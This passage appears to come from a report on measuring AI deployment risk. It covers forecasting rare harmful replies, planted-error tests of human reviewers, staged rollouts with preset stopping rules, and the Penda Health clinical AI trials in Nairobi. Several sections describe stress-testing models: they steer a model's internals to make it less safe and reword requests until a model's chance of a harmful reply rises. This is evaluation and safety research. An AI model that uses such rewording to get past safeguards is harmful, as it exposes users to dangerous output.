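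### Forecasting failures too rare to observe

Some failures are too rare for OpenAI's replays of old conversations to measure. But at a million messages a day, a failure with a one-in-a-million chance per message would happen about once a day. Two newer methods estimate such risks by measuring how close each query comes to producing a failure, even if the reply is harmless.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimate each query's "elicitation probability", the chance that the model's reply will show a particular behaviour, and use its growth among the riskiest queries to forecast the risk from rarer ones. In an invented example, the riskiest 1% of queries each have at least a 1 in 10,000 (10⁻⁴) chance of producing the behaviour, and the riskiest 0.1% at least 1 in 1,000 (10⁻³). The size of the exponent has fallen by a quarter, from 4 to 3.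 If it falls by another quarter each time the group becomes ten times smaller, the riskiest 0.001% will each have at least about a 10⁻¹·⁷, or 2%, chance. A developer could forecast this from about 1,000 queries, although such a query would turn up only about once in 100,000.

Jones and colleagues fitted this pattern to the ten highest probabilities in each test set and tested the method on Claude models from 2024, mostly with requests for instructions on making dangerous substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the highest risk among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across a wider range of test sizes, 72% were that close. The method's forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical method. The higher rate is worse for safety because forecasts that are too low falsely reassure developers.

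To save computing, most of these tests measured the chance of one fixed sentence, although a model can give the same dangerous instructions in many different words. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, estimate the chance of any harmful reply to a given query. They alter the model's internal activity to make it less safe, sample replies from this altered version, and weight each harmful reply by

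w = probability under the original model / probability under the altered model

If the altered model gives a certain harmful reply one time in 10 and the original gives it one time in 10,000, each such reply from the altered model counts as a thousandth of a failure. This is reweighting again, applied to a model's replies instead of its users. It needs 10 to 20 times fewer samples than querying the original model repeatedly, and can estimate a failure probability of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 replies.

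Their results also show why a single harmless answer is weak evidence of safety. When Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, answered 313 harmful requests once each, it gave a harmful reply to 1.6% of them. After 10,000 attempts at each request, it had given at least one harmful reply to 74% of them.

Wording mattered even more. Angell and colleagues had another model rephrase each request 25 times without trying to trick the model being tested. For one question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the chance of a harmful reply from Phi-4 rose from about one in a million to 19% with the riskiest rewording. New users who ask the same things in different words could therefore see a very different failure rate.

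Both methods rely on future queries resembling the test queries, which the experimental designs ensured. Jones and colleagues drew the test and "deployment" queries from the same generator and did not study changes in what people ask. Angell and colleagues divided the rewordings at random, so nearly every "unseen" query had close variants in the test set. Their method also requires access to the model's internals, and they tried it only on fairly small models giving single replies without extended reasoning.

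The methods could still help with an untried setting if someone can supply realistic queries from it. For example, pharmacists could write 500 questions about doses, and the developer could learn much more by applying the methods to them than by collecting one answer to each. The forecast would depend on whether nurses ask such questions, and it would not account for whether they notice a wrong answer.

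### Testing the missing users and reviewers

If early data lack certain kinds of users, a developer can recruit them for a study, as the UK medical study did with members of the public. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) advises researchers to specify the population, task and setting to which their results are meant to apply, and warns that results from people used to AI may not transfer to people who are not. Researchers should keep the model version fixed during the study and check whether people in the group without AI are using it anyway.

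Such tests cost far more than replaying old queries because researchers have to find and pay participants. They raise few ethical concerns if the cases are fictitious and researchers correct any wrong advice before participants leave. But a person reading about an invented headache has less reason to push for a clear answer than one who is in pain, so the results may differ from those in real use.

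Planted errors measure the reviewers instead. This takes a large sample because reviewers miss only a small share of the errors, and that share is what has to be estimated. If reviewers catch 45 of 50 planted errors, the true share they miss could be anywhere from 3% to 22%. If they catch 450 of 500, the range narrows to roughly 7.5–13%. The main drawback is the time reviewers spend, which in a hospital is time away from patients.

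Planting a wrong dose in a real patient's record would be hard to defend, since the reviewer might miss it. A hospital can use copies of old records instead, or have a second person remove every planted error before anyone acts on it. Reviewers should also agree beforehand to occasional tests and know that the hospital won't use the results to discipline them. Otherwise they may start trying to spot the tests rather than checking for real errors.

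### Rolling out in random order

When a company lets hospitals volunteer to use an AI system first, the early adopters may all have good staff and equipment. If a health service plans to give the system to every hospital, it can choose the order at random. The first hospitals are then a random sample of all the hospitals, and those still waiting serve as a comparison group.

A random draw can still miss an important type of site when the number of sites is small. Suppose 4 of 20 hospitals lack the staff to check the AI's advice. If five hospitals are drawn at random to start first, there is a 28% chance that none of the four is among them. Grouping the hospitals by staffing and drawing some from each group removes that risk with little extra effort.

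Randomising the order in which sites get the system makes some patients wait for something that may help them and exposes others early to something that may harm them. This is easiest to justify when nobody knows whether the system will help or harm, and when the supplier can train staff at only a few sites at a time anyway. The supplier also gives up the convenience of starting with its most enthusiastic customers. It could fix the obvious faults with volunteers first and then randomise the other sites, as long as it doesn't use the volunteers' failure rate to predict the rate at those sites.

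### Expanding in stages with limits set in advance

In a staged expansion, the developer allows a limited number of new uses, checks the results and continues only if they meet a standard it chose beforehand. Suppose it allows 300 dose checks and will stop if it finds one serious error. If the true error rate is 1%, this rule will stop the expansion 95% of the time. If the true rate is an acceptable 0.1%, the rule will still stop it 26% of the time.

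Allowing one error and stopping at the second would reduce such false alarms to about 4%, but a system with a 1% error rate would then pass 20% of the time instead of 5%. The developer should choose between these risks before seeing the results, because afterwards it will be tempting to discount a single error on the grounds that the patient was unusual.

Testing a system by deploying it can itself cause harm. By the 3/n rule, ruling out a fatal error rate of 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 uses without a fatal error. If the true rate is 1 in 10,000, that many uses will cause three deaths on average. A rollout large enough to rule out any other failure rate would likewise cause about three failures on average if that were the true rate.

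Developers can avoid much of this harm by starting in shadow mode, where the system produces answers that staff don't see. Experts then compare a sample of those answers with what happened. Shadow mode measures the system's errors but not how people respond to them, so in the next stage staff have to see the answers, at first with a second person checking. Each stage must last long enough for failures to appear. A wrong dose may do harm within hours, but a tax authority may not question a wrong return for years.

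### Penda Health's clinics in Nairobi

Penda Health, a Kenyan company that runs clinics in and around Nairobi, has gone through several of these stages with one tool, AI Consult. Clinical officers, who have three years of training and a supervised internship, see most of its patients. AI Consult, which runs on OpenAI's GPT-4o, reads their notes during the visit and shows green for no concerns, yellow for moderate ones and red for serious ones. Officers have to acknowledge a red alert but can ignore the advice.

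*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports that Penda audited 100 random cases from an earlier version of its tool in 2024. One case had too few notes to assess, and the auditors found no harmful advice in the other 99. By the 3/n rule, up to 3% of the advice could still have been harmful, which would be 12,000 of Penda's 400,000 visits a year. The audit was a reasonable basis for a larger, monitored test, but not for assuming that the tool was safe.

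In January 2025 Penda gave a new version of the tool to a randomly chosen half of the officers at each of 15 clinics and ran it in shadow mode, with alerts hidden, for the rest. When many officers used the tool at once, it responded too slowly to be useful. Testing had missed this fault, which Penda then fixed. At first, officers who could see the alerts left serious ones unresolved in 35–40% of visits, about as often as officers who couldn't see them. After Penda started coaching the officers who saw alerts and showing them how they compared with colleagues, the rate among these officers fell to 20%, while the other group's stayed around 40%.

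Doctors who didn't know which officers had the tool rated the notes from a sample of visits. In the first month, officers with the tool made 4% fewer treatment errors, a difference that could have been due to chance. In the following weeks, they made 13% fewer treatment errors and 16% fewer diagnostic errors. A forecast based on the first month would have understated the benefit, but a clinic that doesn't coach its staff might never do better than the first month's result. OpenAI paid for this study and took part in the analysis.

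A separate trial, designed and analysed without OpenAI's involvement, measured patient outcomes. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomly assigned 103 officers to work with or without the tool and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. They counted a treatment failure if, within 14 days, a patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned higher-level care or suffered a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis.

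Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients whose officers had the tool and 2.0% of the others. After adjustment for clinic and officer, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, though the uncertainty range ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The mix of clinics differed between the two groups, which may explain the reversal. One clinic supplied 23% of the patients in the AI group and 9% of the others. Pairing officers within each clinic, as Penda did in its earlier rollout, would probably have made the groups more similar.

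*AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* (2026), NIHR Birmingham BRC's June announcement of the results, emphasised better decisions. Reviewers rated the diagnoses and treatment plans in the AI group's notes more highly, but the trial did not show that patients did better. A developer that counted only errors in the notes would therefore have reported a clearer success.

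The trial also tested how well the officers reviewed the AI's advice. An expert panel examined 1,000 pieces of advice from red alerts and judged 4.2% at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. Officers followed the advice fully in 20% of cases and partly in 57%. The panel thought the officers' choice was justified in only 28% of cases, which suggests leaving the final decision to a clinician was a weak safeguard and often kept good advice from being followed.

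The two groups had 27 hospital admissions and 6 deaths in total, and reviewers attributed none of them to the tool. By the 3/n rule, finding no serious harms from the tool among the 4,693 patients in the AI group is still consistent with a rate of up to about 6 per 10,000 patients, or roughly 250 a year across all of Penda's visits. Detecting modest differences in rare events would have taken more than 100,000 patients, and the organisers decided not to extend the trial.

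An independent board reviewed safety after the first 1,000 patients and could recommend stopping. But the researchers set no formal stopping rules for effectiveness, because the tool only advised clinicians, and they acknowledge that they had no prespecified safety framework either. Numerical limits would matter more for a tool that acts without a clinician.

The AI cost about four US cents per patient. Evaluating it took far more labour, because research assistants phoned patients 3 and 14 days after each visit and family physicians judged the outcomes. Consent also affected who was in the data. The earlier study used only visits by patients who had signed Penda's general consent form, which left out 22% of eligible visits. In the trial, each patient was asked for consent separately and only 3% of eligible patients declined, but people who needed emergency care or could not give consent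 were excluded. Those exclusions protect patients but also remove some of the cases in which a wrong answer could do the most damage.

All of these results come from one private urban network that already had electronic records and regular clinical audits. Agweyu and colleagues suggest that clinics with lower standards might benefit more from the tool. Those clinics might also be less able to catch its mistakes, and the trial has no data on either possibility. There are still no comparable cases for a rural public clinic, so a health ministry that wanted to use the tool there would have good reason to start again in shadow mode.
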